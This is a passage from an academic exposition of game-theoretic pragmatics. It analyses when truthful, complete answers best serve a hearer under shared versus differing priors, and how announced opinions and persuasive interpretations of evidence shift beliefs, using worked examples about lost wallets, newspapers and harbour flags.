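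The speaker needs to know the hearer's beliefs to choose among the partial answers. Suppose she has already learned that world 2 is out. If he says nothing, she will give the station a chance of only 2/5 and go to the Palace, so his silence, which was harmless before, now misleads her. The answer "World 1 or 3" sends her to the station whether or not she has already ruled out world 2, so he should give that answer if he doesn't know whether she has.

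The hearer may also know things the speaker doesn't. The condition then fails as written, because after hearing K she knows more than he does. But if they share a prior, a similar argument shows that the full answer is still best. Whatever her private evidence is, after hearing K she will choose the best action given both people's evidence, and no other answer can do better. The speaker doesn't know which action this will be, but he can average over what she might know. The passer-by who mentioned van den Berg's name was relying on the hearer in this way.

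### Why neither person gains by changing strategy

The proof covers a single conversation. To study how well the method works over many conversations, Benz uses a *signalling game*, a kind of model that the philosopher David Lewis introduced to study how words get their meanings. Chance selects a world and then what the speaker knows about it. The speaker chooses a sentence, and the hearer, who observes only the sentence, chooses an action. The speaker's strategy specifies what to say in each state of knowledge, and the hearer's strategy specifies what to do after each sentence.

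Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither person could raise their expected payoff by changing only their own strategy. Even a speaker who never says anything and a hearer who ignores whatever she hears meet this weak requirement, since neither can improve matters alone. Benz proves the stronger result that when the speaker uses backward induction and the hearer updates literally, their strategies form an equilibrium and no other pair of strategies has a higher expected payoff.

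This is because the speaker already leads the hearer to the best action in each state of knowledge, so the pair also does as well as possible on average.

This result answers a technical doubt about backward induction. The method is normally meant for games in which players know all the earlier moves, but here the hearer does not know what chance revealed to the speaker. Benz and Stevens therefore call the claim that it suits signalling games nontrivial. Benz and van Rooij had already proved a similar equilibrium result, which holds whatever probabilities the hearer assigns to the speaker's possible states of knowledge. This is useful because a tourist asking about a shop has no good way to estimate how likely it is that a passer-by has been there, has heard about it or is guessing.

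Benz's result requires the speaker's probabilities to match the objective frequencies. For example, if speakers in a certain state of knowledge give world 1 a probability of 1/2, world 1 must be the actual world half the time when a speaker is in that state. A shared prior doesn't ensure this, because the speaker and hearer can share a prior that is badly wrong. The full answer would then still be best by the speaker's probabilities, but the pair might do better on average with another strategy.

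Even an accurate prior may not be enough. Suppose a wallet is equally often in a café, a library or a bank, and the speaker is twice as likely to learn only that it isn't in the bank when it is in the library as when it is in the café. When he knows only this, the wallet is in the library two-thirds of the time, but conditioning on "not in the bank" gives the library a probability of 1/2. Benz shows that when the hearer's probabilities match the frequencies, the speaker's can both match them and satisfy the shared-prior condition only if he is equally likely to reach his state of knowledge in every world it leaves open. The mismatch can be avoided by including how he learned what he knows in the description of each world, but the full answer then has to include this too.

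Accurate probabilities matter less when the speaker has *decisive knowledge*, meaning that one action is best in every world he considers possible. For such speakers, Benz proves the equilibrium result on the much weaker assumption that they never rule out the actual world. A passer-by who knows that the station has Italian newspapers can be quite wrong about how likely the Palace is to have them without harming the tourist.

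### Common interests and literal hearers

The second step of the proof assumes that both people want the same outcome. Suppose the passer-by owns the Palace and earns 1 whenever a tourist visits it, whether or not she finds a newspaper. If he knows that only the station has newspapers, the full answer earns him nothing and "At the Palace" earns him 1. Even if they share a prior and he tells her everything he knows, they will still disagree about where she should go. For such cases, *Relevance in Cooperation and Conflict* distinguishes what is relevant to the speaker's goals from what is relevant to the hearer's. Benz and van Rooij acknowledge that without full cooperation, the hearer can no longer infer what the speaker meant from the assumption that he gave the best answer.

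The two don't have to care equally, though. If finding a newspaper is worth 1 to her and only 0.1 to him, they still rank her actions in the same order whenever they have the same beliefs, so the proof works as before.

The second step also relies on literal update. If the hearer reads more into the full answer than it states, she may not end up with the speaker's beliefs. Suppose he knows only that John or Mary came to the party and says so. She may conclude, as people often do, that they did not both come. She then believes something he doesn't, even though he has told her everything he knows. The equilibrium result makes this less worrying, because a hearer who understands how the speaker chooses his answers cannot gain by responding differently. But the result doesn't cover a hearer who overestimates what the speaker knows, so he may have to add that John and Mary could both have come.

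### When the speaker has no words for the truth

The proof shows that a certain proposition is the best answer, but the speaker needs a sentence that expresses it. Benz assumes that the speaker always has one. Without that assumption, a shared prior may not guarantee a truthful answer.

Suppose a harbour master signals to ships with flags. A captain, the hearer, can enter the harbour now or wait. She can enter safely at high or middling tide but will run aground at low tide, and she thinks the three tides are equally likely.

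| World | Tide | Captain's probability | Payoff for entering | Payoff for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | middling | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | low | 1/3 | −5 | 0 |

The harbour master knows the tide isn't low but can't tell whether it is high or middling, so he gives each a probability of 1/2. The captain would do the same if she knew what he knows, so the shared-prior condition holds. But he has only two flags, one for "high tide" and one for "low tide".

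If he raises neither flag, she expects (1 + 1 − 5)/3 = −1 from entering, so she waits and gets 0. If he raises the "high tide" flag, she enters. He is certain that this will yield 1, although he thinks the flag has an even chance of being false. He knows the "low tide" flag is false, and it would make her wait. Raising no flag is therefore his only truthful option, and it yields 1 less than raising the "high tide" flag. A third flag for "not low tide" would solve the problem, since it would be true and she would enter.

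Benz and Stevens mention this limitation, noting that a speaker without the right sentence may have to choose an underinformative one. The language doesn't need to express K exactly, since any truthful message that didn't mislead would be just as good, but the harbour master has no such message. Benz and van Rooij's equilibrium result requires some message to be worth as much as the best action allows, ignoring the message's cost. The "high tide" flag meets this requirement, so to guarantee a truthful answer, we also need such a message to be true. Their earlier assumption that some message expresses K is enough.

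The failure also depends on the captain taking the flags literally. If she knew that the harbour master could always recognise a low tide and always signalled it, she would infer that she could enter when she saw no flag. Alternatively, he might raise the "high tide" flag whenever the tide wasn't low. Once captains knew this, the flag would indicate only that the tide wasn't low. Lewis defined a signal's meaning by what it indicates in this way, so by his definition the harbour master would no longer be making an unsupported claim when he raised the flag.

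### When the truth takes more effort

A sentence for K may exist but take extra effort to use. Suppose the harbour master can signal "not low tide" with a combination of flags, and the extra effort reduces the payoff he shares with the captain by 0.3. The truthful signal is then worth 0.7, while the "high tide" flag is worth 1. A false answer can beat the full answer by at most the effort it saves, because the full answer is worth M before effort is subtracted and no answer is worth more. If the effort is small compared with what depends on the hearer's action, the speaker has little to gain by lying.

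Benz's costs are *nominal*, meaning they only break ties, but they still make it harder to prove that no other pair of strategies does better. In a version of the model that allows for slips and requests for clarification, Benz considers a speaker who says "A" and snaps his fingers to mean there is a garage round the corner. This code could take less effort than the ordinary sentence, so the proof has to treat nominal costs as zero.

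Small differences in effort can also favour an untruthful answer. If effort is ignored, the "high tide" flag and the combination for "not low tide" have the same payoff, because the captain enters the harbour either way. If raising more flags takes even slightly more effort, a harbour master who cared only about the payoff would raise the single flag. So even when the two people share a prior, the model needs its separate rule that speakers say only what they are certain of.

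## What goes wrong when the priors differ?

With a shared prior, the full answer K is safe because, after hearing it, the hearer has the speaker's beliefs and chooses as he would. If their priors differ, she can learn everything he knows and still prefer a different action. We can isolate the effect of the priors by making everything else as favourable as possible: the speaker and hearer want the same outcome, she updates on the literal meaning of what he says, he knows her prior, and he can express any proposition without penalty.

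Benz refers readers to *Utility and Relevance of Answers* for support problems without the shared-prior condition. That chapter's proof about diverging expectations concerns speakers who choose answers by relevance and so sometimes mislead the hearer. A speaker who uses backward induction avoids that mistake, but he can still find that no truthful answer, or only an incomplete one, does what he wants. The cases, the test and the bound below follow from the definition of a support problem and do not come from Benz's papers.

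### When both have the same evidence

The two friends who have spent the day together are the simplest case. The speaker gives the café a probability of 0.8 and the hearer gives it 0.3. The speaker must give a truthful answer probability 1, so it has to include every world he holds possible. If the hearer holds only those same worlds possible, she is already certain of any such answer, and conditioning on it changes her probabilities no more than silence would. The same argument works for any number of worlds. Two people with the same evidence could disagree about the probabilities of a thousand worlds, and no truthful answer would change the hearer's probabilities.

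The speaker therefore gives the hearer a 0.2 chance of finding the wallet if he tells her the truth, and a 0.8 chance if he lies and says it is in the café. By her probabilities, the lie lowers her chance from 0.7 to 0.3. Neither of them has any evidence left that could settle who is right.

A difference in priors does harm only if it changes the hearer's choice. The hearer goes wherever she thinks the wallet is more likely to be, so the two disagree about what she should do only if one of them puts the probability that it is in the café above 1/2 and the other puts it below. A speaker at 0.99 and a hearer at 0.51 would choose the same building. At 0.51 and 0.49 they would choose different ones, although the speaker would lose only 0.02 by telling the truth. For the driver who has run out of petrol, walking to the garage is worthwhile if the chance of finding petrol there is better than 1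 in 11. A speaker who put that chance at 0.8 and a hearer who put it at 0.3 would both want her to walk.

Sometimes even a lie won't get the hearer to do what the speaker thinks is best. Suppose the woman could also phone both buildings, which would recover the wallet eight times in ten wherever it is. The speaker now thinks the café and the library are equally likely, so he wants her to phone. She gives the café a probability of 0.9 and sets off for it. If he tells her which building the wallet is in, she will go to that building. No statement about where the wallet is will make her phone, because phoning is the best choice only for someone who is unsure.

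To get her to phone, he would need a weaker falsehood. He could invent a witness who is right three times in four and say this witness named the library. Her odds on the café would fall from 9:1 to 3:1, a probability of 0.75, and she would phone. The two-world model cannot represent this lie because its worlds don't include what witnesses report.

### When only the speaker has new evidence

Now suppose the wallet may be in the café, the library or a bank. The hearer has time for only one trip. She can search both the café and the bank, which are on the same square, or she can search the library, which is across town. Action a is the trip to the square, and action b is the trip to the library.

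| World | Where the wallet is | Hearer's prior | Speaker's prior | Payoff of a | Payoff of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | café | 0.2 | 0.35 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | library | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | bank | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

At first they agree that she should go to the square. She puts her chance of success there at 0.7, and he puts it at 0.85. Then he phones the bank and learns that the wallet isn't there. He rules out world 3 and rescales the other probabilities to 0.7 for the café and 0.3 for the library, so he still wants her to go to the square.

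If he tells her about the call, she also drops world 3. Her probabilities become 0.4 for the café and 0.6 for the library, and she goes to the library, which he values at 0.3. If he says nothing, she goes to the square, which he values at 0.7. These are his only truthful answers, because he must include worlds 1 and 2 and can only choose whether to include world 3. So silence is his best answer, and no lie would do better, because silence already leads her to the action he thinks best.

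So the speaker can achieve his aim without saying anything false, but only by withholding his evidence. The full answer fails here, whereas in the four-world newspaper example, where the two people shared a prior, it was safe and a vaguer truth sent the tourist to the wrong shop.

The friends interpret the phone call in the same way, so the speaker's odds on the café against the library are 3.5 times the hearer's both before and after it. This disagreement didn't affect their choice before the call, because each gave the bank a probability of 0.5, which was enough to make the square the better trip for both. Two people who agree about what to do can therefore stop agreeing when they both learn a fact that neither disputes.

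Silence works here because it leaves the hearer with a belief the speaker knows is false. She goes to the square mainly for the bank, and he wants her there for the café. By his probabilities, she is too hopeful about the bank and not hopeful enough about the café, and the two errors happen to cancel. They wouldn't if she had started with little hope of the bank. If she gave the café 0.38, the library 0.57 and the bank 0.05, her odds between the café and the library would be the same as before, but she would go to the library whether or not he told her about the call.

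The hearer could object that silence is the misleading answer. Benz credits the linguist Michael Franke with observing that misleadingness can be defined from the speaker's perspective or the hearer's. The two definitions coincide if the speaker's probabilities come from the hearer's by conditioning, but his don't in this example. Each of his two truthful answers misleads her by one of the definitions. The full answer misleads her by the speaker's beliefs, with a loss of 0.4. Silence misleads her by the beliefs she would have if she knew what he knows, with a loss of 0.2, because she would then prefer the library.

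### Testing whether a truthful answer will do

Let M again be the expected payoff, by the speaker's probabilities, of the action he thinks best. In all these cases, a truthful answer can achieve the speaker's aim exactly when some proposition containing K leads the hearer only to actions that the speaker thinks best.

The truthful answers are the propositions that contain K. As with a shared prior, an answer is worth M only if every action it might lead to is worth M.

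If some proposition passes the test, the speaker gains nothing by lying, because no answer, true or false, is worth more than M. If none passes, telling the truth gives him less than M, and he may do better with a false answer if it leads her to an action he prefers. When the two share a prior, K itself always passes. When their priors differ, K may fail while a vaguer answer passes, as happened after the phone call, or every answer may fail, as happened when the friends had the same evidence.

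If the speaker has ruled out n worlds that the hearer still considers possible, he has 2ⁿ truthful answers to choose from, because his answer can either exclude or keep each of those worlds. The friends with the same evidence have no such worlds, so their only truthful answer tells the hearer nothing new. The speaker who phoned the bank has ruled out one such world, so he has two truthful answers.

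When there are only two actions, he doesn't have to try every answer. Let a be the action he prefers and b the other. For each world, he multiplies the hearer's probability by the advantage of a over b:

d(w) = Pₕ(w) · [u(a, w) − u(b, w)].

After any answer, she takes a if these numbers sum to more than zero over the worlds that the answer leaves open, and b if they sum to less. A truthful speaker can't remove any world in K. To persuade her to take a, he wants to keep the worlds outside K where a is better and remove those where b is better. That answer makes the sum as large as a truthful answer can, so if it doesn't persuade her, no truthful answer will.

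For the speaker who phoned the bank, the worlds in K contribute 0.2 for the café and −0.3 for the library, a total of −0.1, so the full answer sends her to the library. Keeping the bank adds 0.5 and raises the total to 0.4, so silence sends her to the square.

Adding a post office to the example shows what this rule can require of a speaker. The post office is next to the library, so one trip across town covers both. The hearer gives the café a probability of 0.2, the library 0.25, the bank 0.2 and the post office 0.35. The speaker has phoned the bank and the post office, and neither has the wallet, so he still gives the café 0.7 and the library 0.3.

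| Truthful answer | Hearer's chance on the square | She goes to | Value by the speaker's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | library | 0.3 |
| "Not in the bank" | 0.25 | library | 0.3 |
| "Not in the post office" | 0.62 | square | 0.7 |
| "Not in the bank or the post office" | 0.44 | library | 0.3 |

The only one of the four answers that works is to report the call that counts in favour of the square and leave out the one that counts against it. A speaker who does this behaves like the advocate for whom Merin's measure of argumentative force was a sensible guide. But he wants only what the hearer wants, and he selects his evidence because he thinks she would draw the wrong conclusion if she heard all of it.

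### When the speaker knows which action is best

If the speaker has decisive knowledge, meaning that he knows which action is best, the full answer works whatever the hearer's prior is, as long as she hasn't ruled out any world he considers possible.

After the speaker says K, the hearer gives positive probability to every world in K and to no others. Action a is best in all of these worlds, so no other action can have a higher expected payoff, whatever weights she puts on them. Another action b can tie with a only if it is equally good in every world in K. In that case b is also best in every world the speaker holds possible, and he doesn't mind if she takes it.

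Suppose the speaker learns that the wallet was handed in on the square, but not whether at the café or the bank. He gives the café a probability of 0.9, and the hearer gives it 0.01. They disagree as much as before about where the wallet is, but they both want her to go to the square. A prior matters only through the relative weights it gives to worlds that remain open, and here those weights don't affect the choice.

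He can also recommend an action instead of listing what he knows. Benz and van Rooij write O(a) for the set of worlds in which action a is best. A speaker with decisive knowledge of a is certain of O(a), so his recommendation, "The square is the right place to look", is a truthful statement of fact, and it works for the same reason that K does. The friend who gives the café a probability of 0.8 can't truthfully recommend it this way, because he isn't certain that it is the right place.

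Benz and van Rooij call a support problem well-behaved only if the hearer hasn't ruled out any world in K. Benz had already noted in a footnote to the 2004 paper that his result for the newspaper example needs an assumption like this. Suppose the passer-by knows that the station has Italian newspapers and thinks there is only a 0.1 chance that the Palace does. The tourist is certain that the Palace has them. If the passer-by says "At the station", she thinks that she would succeed at either place. If she breaks ties in favour of the Palace, he puts her chance of success at 0.1.

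The full answer doesn't help the tourist either, because she already gives probability zero to the worlds in which only the station has newspapers, and conditioning can't raise it. Even "Not at the Palace" would be useless, because he isn't certain of it and the model has no rule for how she should react to something she gives probability zero. The problem arises only because she considers the two actions equally good. If a is strictly better than every alternative throughout K, she only needs to consider at least one world in K possible.

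A speaker who is nearly certain can still expect a large loss from being honest. If he gave the café a probability of 0.99 and the hearer, with the same evidence, stayed at 0.3, she would go to the library and he would estimate the expected loss from his honesty at 0.98. If he were certain, he could say "It's in the café", and the loss would be zero. The difference arises because the definition of a truthful answer lets him state what he is certain of but gives him no way to convey a high probability. This matters less if he reached 0.99 through evidence that she lacks and would interpret as he does, since he can then report that evidence.

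Decisive knowledge also preserves some of what a hearer can infer from an answer, such as the driver's conclusion that the garage was open. Benz and van Rooij derive that conclusion from decisive knowledge and a well-behaved support problem, without using a shared prior. Without decisive knowledge, the hearer can't even conclude that she would approve of her action if she knew what the speaker knows. For example, the woman whose friend kept quiet about the bank would not approve of hers.

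### How much the full answer can cost

Small differences between priors ought to do less harm than large ones, and this is true in a definite sense if we measure the difference after both people have taken in K. The usual measure is the *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that two people give to any one proposition. Let p(w) be the speaker's probability for a world, and q(w) the probability the hearer would give it after hearing the full answer. The distance between them is

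δ = ½ Σ |p(w) − q(w)|, summed over all worlds w.

If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the speaker loses at most 2δ by giving the full answer. To see this, let a be the action he thinks best and b the action she takes after hearing K, and let D(w) = u(a, w) − u(b, w), which lies between −1 and 1.

1. The speaker's loss from the full answer is L = Σ p(w) · D(w).
2. The hearer expects to gain G = −Σ q(w) · D(w) by taking b and not a. G is never negative, because she takes the action that looks best to her.
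3. Adding the two gives L + G = Σ [p(w) − q(w)] · D(w). Since D(w) lies between −1 and 1, this is at most Σ |p(w) − q(w)|, which is 2δ.
4. Since G is at least zero, L is at most 2δ.

In the wallet case with two worlds, δ is 0.5. The speaker's loss of 0.6 and the hearer's expected gain of 0.4 add up to 1, which is 2δ. After the phone call to the bank, δ is 0.3, and the loss of 0.4 and the gain of 0.2 again add up to 2δ. The loss alone reaches the bound of 2δ when the hearer is indifferent and picks the option the speaker thinks is worse. If she gave the café a probability of 1/2 and went to the library, a speaker who gave the café 0.8 would lose 0.6, which is 2δ because δ is 0.3. So no smaller multiple of δ would cover every case.

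The bound also limits how much the speaker can gain by lying. No answer is worth more than M, so no false answer can beat the full answer by more than 2δ. This limit is 0.1 if the two people's informed probabilities never differ by more than 0.05, and zero if they don't differ at all, as with a shared prior. For payoffs on another scale, the bound is multiplied by the gap between the best and worst payoffs. The captain in the harbour example could gain 1 or lose 5, a gap of 6, so with a distance of 0.05 between her and the harbour master, a false answer could beat the full answer by at most 0.6.

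When δ is 1/2 or more, the bound is uninformative, since a loss can't exceed 1 anyway. The bound can also greatly overstate how much a speaker must lose by being honest, because it applies only to the full answer. The speaker who phoned the bank lost 0.4 by telling the whole truth but would have lost nothing by keeping quiet.

He also cannot safely use their priors to judge how far apart the two people will be after new evidence. The two friends' probabilities were 0.15 apart before the phone call and 0.3 apart afterwards. Both had given K a probability of 1/2, so conditioning on it doubled their probabilities for the café and the library, and therefore doubled the gaps between those probabilities. Less expected evidence magnifies a difference more. If both give K a probability of 0.05, conditioning multiplies the gaps inside it by 20, and a distance of 0.02 that lies entirely within K becomes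 0.4. People who agree closely about ordinary matters may therefore be far apart after a surprise, which is often when one of them needs the other's advice.

### Two shops with one supplier

Benz gives an example in which the speaker's news is true and directly relevant but sends the hearer to the wrong place. The Amsterdam strike is on again, and both the speaker and the tourist know she would much rather buy her Italian newspaper at the station than at the Palace. The speaker learns that the Palace has received Italian newspapers. He also knows that the two shops have the same supplier, who favours neither, so the station very probably has them too. The tourist thinks the shops probably have different suppliers, so the news sends her to the Palace.

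If the speaker says "The Palace got Italian newspapers today", the hearer will go to the Palace, because she learns almost nothing about the station from his answer. Yet he thinks she would do better at the station. Benz uses the story to show that a speaker must consider what the hearer believes, since the answer looks excellent if he considers only what he knows.

Suppose a newspaper from the station is worth 1 and one from the Palace 0.7. The tourist gives each shop a 0.5 probability of having newspapers, so she would go to the station if he said nothing. She thinks the shops have the same supplier with probability 0.1. If they do, she thinks a delivery to one makes a delivery to the other 0.9 likely, and if they don't, the deliveries are independent. When she hears that the Palace has newspapers, her probability for the station rises only to 0.54, so she expects less there than the 0.7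 she is sure to get at the Palace. The speaker puts the station at 0.9, so by his estimate his answer leaves her 0.2 worse off.

He can fix this by naming the supplier. If he says "The Palace got Italian newspapers, and the station has the same supplier", she too gives the station a probability of 0.9 and goes there. Both people now have the same beliefs, so their priors never differed in this version of the story. The speaker had two pieces of evidence and had reported only one. The difference looked like a disagreement only because the worlds, as first described, specified which shops had newspapers but not who supplied them.

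The same can happen when both people's probabilities are accurate. In an earlier example, the speaker learned only that a wallet wasn't in the bank, and he was more likely to learn this if it was in the library than if it was in the café. He therefore gave the library a probability of 2/3, but a hearer who conditioned on "not in the bank" gave it 1/2.

This mismatch can lead her to search a place the speaker considers the worse choice. Suppose the wallet is worth 1 if she finds it in the café or the bank but only 0.8 in the library, which is further away. After hearing "not in the bank", she expects 0.5 from the café and 0.4 from the library, so she goes to the café. The speaker expects 0.33 from the café and 0.53 from the library, so he wants her to go to the library. Silence wouldn't send her there either, so neither truthful answer about the wallet's location achieves his aim. But if he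 explains how he learned that the wallet wasn't in the bank, and she accepts his account of how such news usually reaches him, she will also give the library a probability of 2/3.

In the newspaper story, naming the supplier works only if the tourist agrees about what sharing a supplier implies. She might think that a supplier who is short of newspapers serves one shop first, and put the station's chance at only 0.6 even when she knows that the Palace has received its delivery from the same firm. She would still prefer the Palace, at 0.7. If she and the speaker have seen the same past deliveries and draw different conclusions from them, he has no further facts to report. He would do better not to mention the Palace's delivery, since she was on her way to the station before he spoke.

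## What can a truthful speaker add when both have the same evidence?

The friend who gives the café a probability of 0.8 has no facts left that could persuade the hearer. People in his position usually still say what they think or explain what the evidence means. Either response can be sincere, but it may not give the hearer a reason to change her mind.

### An opinion as evidence

"I put the café at 80 per cent" is a true statement about the speaker. The hearer can learn something about the wallet from it only if his opinion depends on evidence that she doesn't have. Suppose she knows what probability he started from and suspects that he has since found something new. His odds now, divided by his odds at the start, give the factor by which the new evidence moved him. She can multiply her own odds by the same factor:

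her new odds = her old odds × (his stated odds ÷ his starting odds).

She starts at 0.3 and he says 0.8. The effect on her depends on where she thinks he began:

| His starting probability, as she understands it | Strength of his hidden evidence | Her new probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9.3 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 2.7 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.30 |

If the hearer thinks she and the speaker share a prior, she adopts his opinion outright. If she knows that his prior was 0.8 and that he has learned nothing since, she learns nothing new from his statement.

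Often she won't know whether his 0.8 reflects his prior or evidence she lacks. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that he has always been at 0.8, with no evidence of his own, or that he started at 0.3, as she did, and then found a clue. The clue turns up with probability 0.56 if the wallet is in the café and 0.06 if it is in the library, so finding it takes someone from 0.3 to 0.8. When he says 0.8, her probability rises only to 0.39, because he would say this wherever the wallet was if 0.8 were his prior, and he had only about a one in five chance of finding the clue if he started at 0.3. She therefore attributes his remark mostly to his prior and still goes to the library.

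### Separating the evidence from the prior

Sethi and Yildiz (2012), in *Public Disagreement*, study people who truthfully announce their opinions, hear the others' opinions, and revise their own, repeating the process until no one's opinion changes. Each person's prior and evidence are both private.

To see how their model works, suppose that the two friends have separate evidence about when she lost the wallet, measured in hours after noon. Each begins with a best guess, the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1. Each then gets a private reading of the true time, with a random error of variance τ². The resulting opinion is a weighted average:

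opinion = α · starting guess + (1 − α) · reading, where α = τ²/(1 + τ²).

If τ² is 1, the opinion lies halfway between the guess and the reading. A hearer who is told "one o'clock" can't tell whether the speaker guessed noon and read two, guessed two and read noon, or guessed and read one. She can only combine the opinion with what she expects his starting guess was.

In one of Sethi and Yildiz's examples, two friends start with the same prior, evidence and opinion, and talking makes them disagree. Both guessed one o'clock, got a reading of one o'clock and announce one o'clock. But the hearer expected the speaker's guess to be around two, with a variance of 1, and he expected hers to be around noon. She reasons that if he leans towards two and still says one, his reading was probably noon. This inference is noisy, so she gives it a quarter of the weight she gives her own opinion and moves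 to 12:48. He reasons the same way in the other direction and moves to 1:12.

More talk doesn't help if the speaker's and hearer's priors are independent. Each can calculate the other's second announcement from their two first announcements, which both have heard, so the second round adds no information and the process stops with some of the evidence still unshared.

The result is very different if the priors are correlated, so that each person's starting guess is evidence about the other's. This could happen if both had drawn on some of the same past facts. In the same example with a correlation of 0.5, Sethi and Yildiz's formulas imply that the hearer now expects the speaker's guess to have been 2:30, because her own guess was later than usual for her. She moves to 12:40 and he moves to 1:20. From the size of her move, he can work out what she expected his guess to be, and from that, what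 her own guess was. He then subtracts her guess from her first announcement to get her reading. She can work out his reading in the same way. In the third round both return to one o'clock, the opinion they would have held if they had shown each other their evidence.

Sethi and Yildiz prove that this also works for larger groups under broad conditions, but they add that it requires far more statistical sophistication than an exchange between people who know each other's priors, and people may not manage it. In the experiment reported in *Diverging Opinions* (2012), subjects discounted information that reached them through other people's actions but not information shown to them directly. Sethi and Yildiz take this as support for their model, in which people give less weight to others' opinions than to their own. *Diverging Opinions* itself suggests that subjects were too sceptical of other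 people's skill at making decisions, which would produce the same discount even if everyone had the same prior.

A speaker can avoid much of this trouble by saying where he started. "I thought 60 per cent this morning and I think 80 per cent now" gives the hearer the factor by which his odds rose, 2.7, which is as useful to her as the evidence itself. This doesn't help the friends with shared evidence, because the speaker can truthfully say only "I thought 80 per cent and I still do".

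A record of finding lost things would make his 0.8 informative, but she has already taken that into account in her 0.3. Sethi and Yildiz likewise define a person's prior as only the part of an opinion that others consider uninformative about the facts, so good judgement about wallets counts as evidence.

### Asking the person one understands

If an opinion mixes evidence with a private prior, the best-informed person isn't always the best person to ask. Sethi and Yildiz (2016), in *Communication with Unknown Perspectives*, consider someone who faces a new question each day and can hear one other person's opinion about it. Every adviser has a lasting *perspective*, which is the mean of his prior, and a level of expertise π that changes from day to day. Expertise is the precision of his evidence, one divided by the variance of its error. The hearer knows his expertise but not his perspective,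 about which she has a belief of precision v. When she uses his opinion to infer what he knows, the variance of the noise is

1/π + 1/(π²v).

The hearer asks the adviser for whom the sum of two terms is lowest. The first term comes from the limits of the adviser's evidence, and the second from her uncertainty about his perspective.

Each time she hears an adviser's opinion, she also learns something about his perspective. If her own expertise is πₕ, her precision v rises by

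(1 + πₕ) / [π(1 + πₕ + π)].

The hearer learns more about the speaker's prior when the speaker knows little, because his opinion then consists mostly of that prior. She also learns more about it when she is well informed herself, because she can then guess what evidence he had.

Suppose expertise always lies between 1 and 2, the hearer's expertise is 1, and she starts with a precision of 0.05 about two advisers, Anna and Bruno.

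| Day | Adviser | Expertise | Precision about perspective | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna | 2 | 0.05 | 5.5 |
| 1 | Bruno | 1 | 0.05 | 21 |
| 2 | Anna | 1 | 0.30 | 4.3 |
| 2 | Bruno | 2 | 0.05 | 5.5 |

On the first day the hearer asks Anna, who knows more. That conversation adds 0.25 to the hearer's precision about Anna's perspective. On the second day Bruno has the greatest possible expertise and Anna the least, but the hearer asks Anna again because she understands Anna better. She then learns more about Anna and nothing about Bruno, so she never asks Bruno.

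With this range of expertise, Sethi and Yildiz find that everyone sticks to their first adviser if the initial precision is below about 0.07, and everyone eventually consults whoever knows most if it is above 0.5. Between those values, chance events early on can leave people with a small circle of familiar advisers, and a population can split into groups that listen only to their own members. No one in the model lies or reasons badly, though the hearer chooses the best adviser for the day's question without considering what she might learn about a stranger for later use.

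### Offering an interpretation

A speaker who can't add evidence can still propose a way to read it. Economists call such a proposal a *model* or a *narrative*; in the terms used so far, it is a set of probabilities for the known evidence, one for each world. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, suppose that the hearer has a prior about the facts and a default reading of the evidence, but doesn't think up new readings herself. When the speaker proposes one, she compares how probable each reading makes the evidence E. This probability is the reading's *fit*:

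fit(m) = Σ Pₕ(w) · Pₘ(E | w), summed over all worlds w.

If his reading fits at least as well as hers, she adopts it and conditions on the evidence as it tells her to.

In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's main example, an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor initially regards every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. In the example, the entrepreneur's true success rate has stayed the same throughout, which gives the next company a 57 per cent chance of succeeding. Someone who wants the investor to invest says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure, so only the last three companies count. If that were right, the chance would be 80 per cent.

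The investor can check how well each reading fits the results. The true reading, a single unknown success rate, gives this particular run a probability of 1/60, or about 1.7 per cent. If a new unknown rate applies after the second company, the probability of two failures is 1/3 and of three successes 1/4, so the run has a probability of 1/12, or about 8.3 per cent. The false reading fits five times better, so she adopts it. The speaker had an advantage because he saw the results before he chose where to put the break. The investor doesn't allow for this, which would mean comparing the true reading with all the breaks he might have proposed.

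The friends can use the same method on the wallet. Suppose both remember a soft thud as she got up from the café table. She has drawn no conclusion from it, because she thinks such a noise has a probability of 0.2 wherever the wallet is. This default reading leaves her probability at 0.3. The table compares this reading with three others.

| Reading of the thud | Probability of a thud if the wallet is in the café | If it is in the library | Fit | Her new probability for the café |
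|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Quite possibly the wallet | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Certainly the wallet | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 1 |
| Bound to happen anyway | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |

If the speaker tells the hearer that the thud was certainly the wallet, she finds this a better explanation of the noise than coincidence and becomes certain that the wallet is in the café. She would have become just as certain if the speaker had claimed to have seen it there.

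He can change her beliefs only so far in this way, because a reading that makes her much more confident of something she thought unlikely can't also make the evidence very probable. Since no probability exceeds 1, her probability for world w after conditioning on E under any reading m is at most P(w)/fit(m). If m has to fit at least as well as her default, her new probability can't exceed P(w) divided by the default's fit. For the thud, this limit is 0.3/0.2, which is more than 1 and so rules nothing out. But if the café's chairs were so noisy that she gave a thud a probability of 0.65 in either case, the limit would be 0.3/0.65, or about 0.46, and no reading of the thud would lead her to go to the café.

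People are therefore easiest to mislead about evidence that surprises them. Schwartzstein and Sunderam conclude that a true explanation protects people least when it involves a lot of chance, as in financial markets, because any particular run of random results is improbable. If the investor would consider every possible reading of the evidence, not only those with a fresh start, the speaker could convince her that the next company has a 99 per cent chance of success.

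An interpretation can move the hearer when a factual answer can't, because she isn't a fully Bayesian reasoner. Such a reasoner would have a prior over worlds described in enough detail to include what caused the thud, so she would already have weighed every explanation. If the hearer had given "certainly the wallet" a weight of 0.1 and coincidence 0.9 before the thud, she would have reached a probability of 0.4 for the café by herself, and the speaker's suggestion would have added nothing. Interpretations work on people who hadn't thought of them, which is true of most people, but the speaker has then supplied a new possibility, and the hearer has no settled view of how likely it was.

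### Several stories at once

The speaker doesn't need to know what the evidence is. In Aina's *Tailored Stories* (2024), the speaker can offer several interpretations before the hearer observes anything. For example, a politician says both that elections are fair and that they may be rigged against him. A supporter who expects him to win will believe the first story if he wins and the second if he loses, and will think he is the rightful president in either case.

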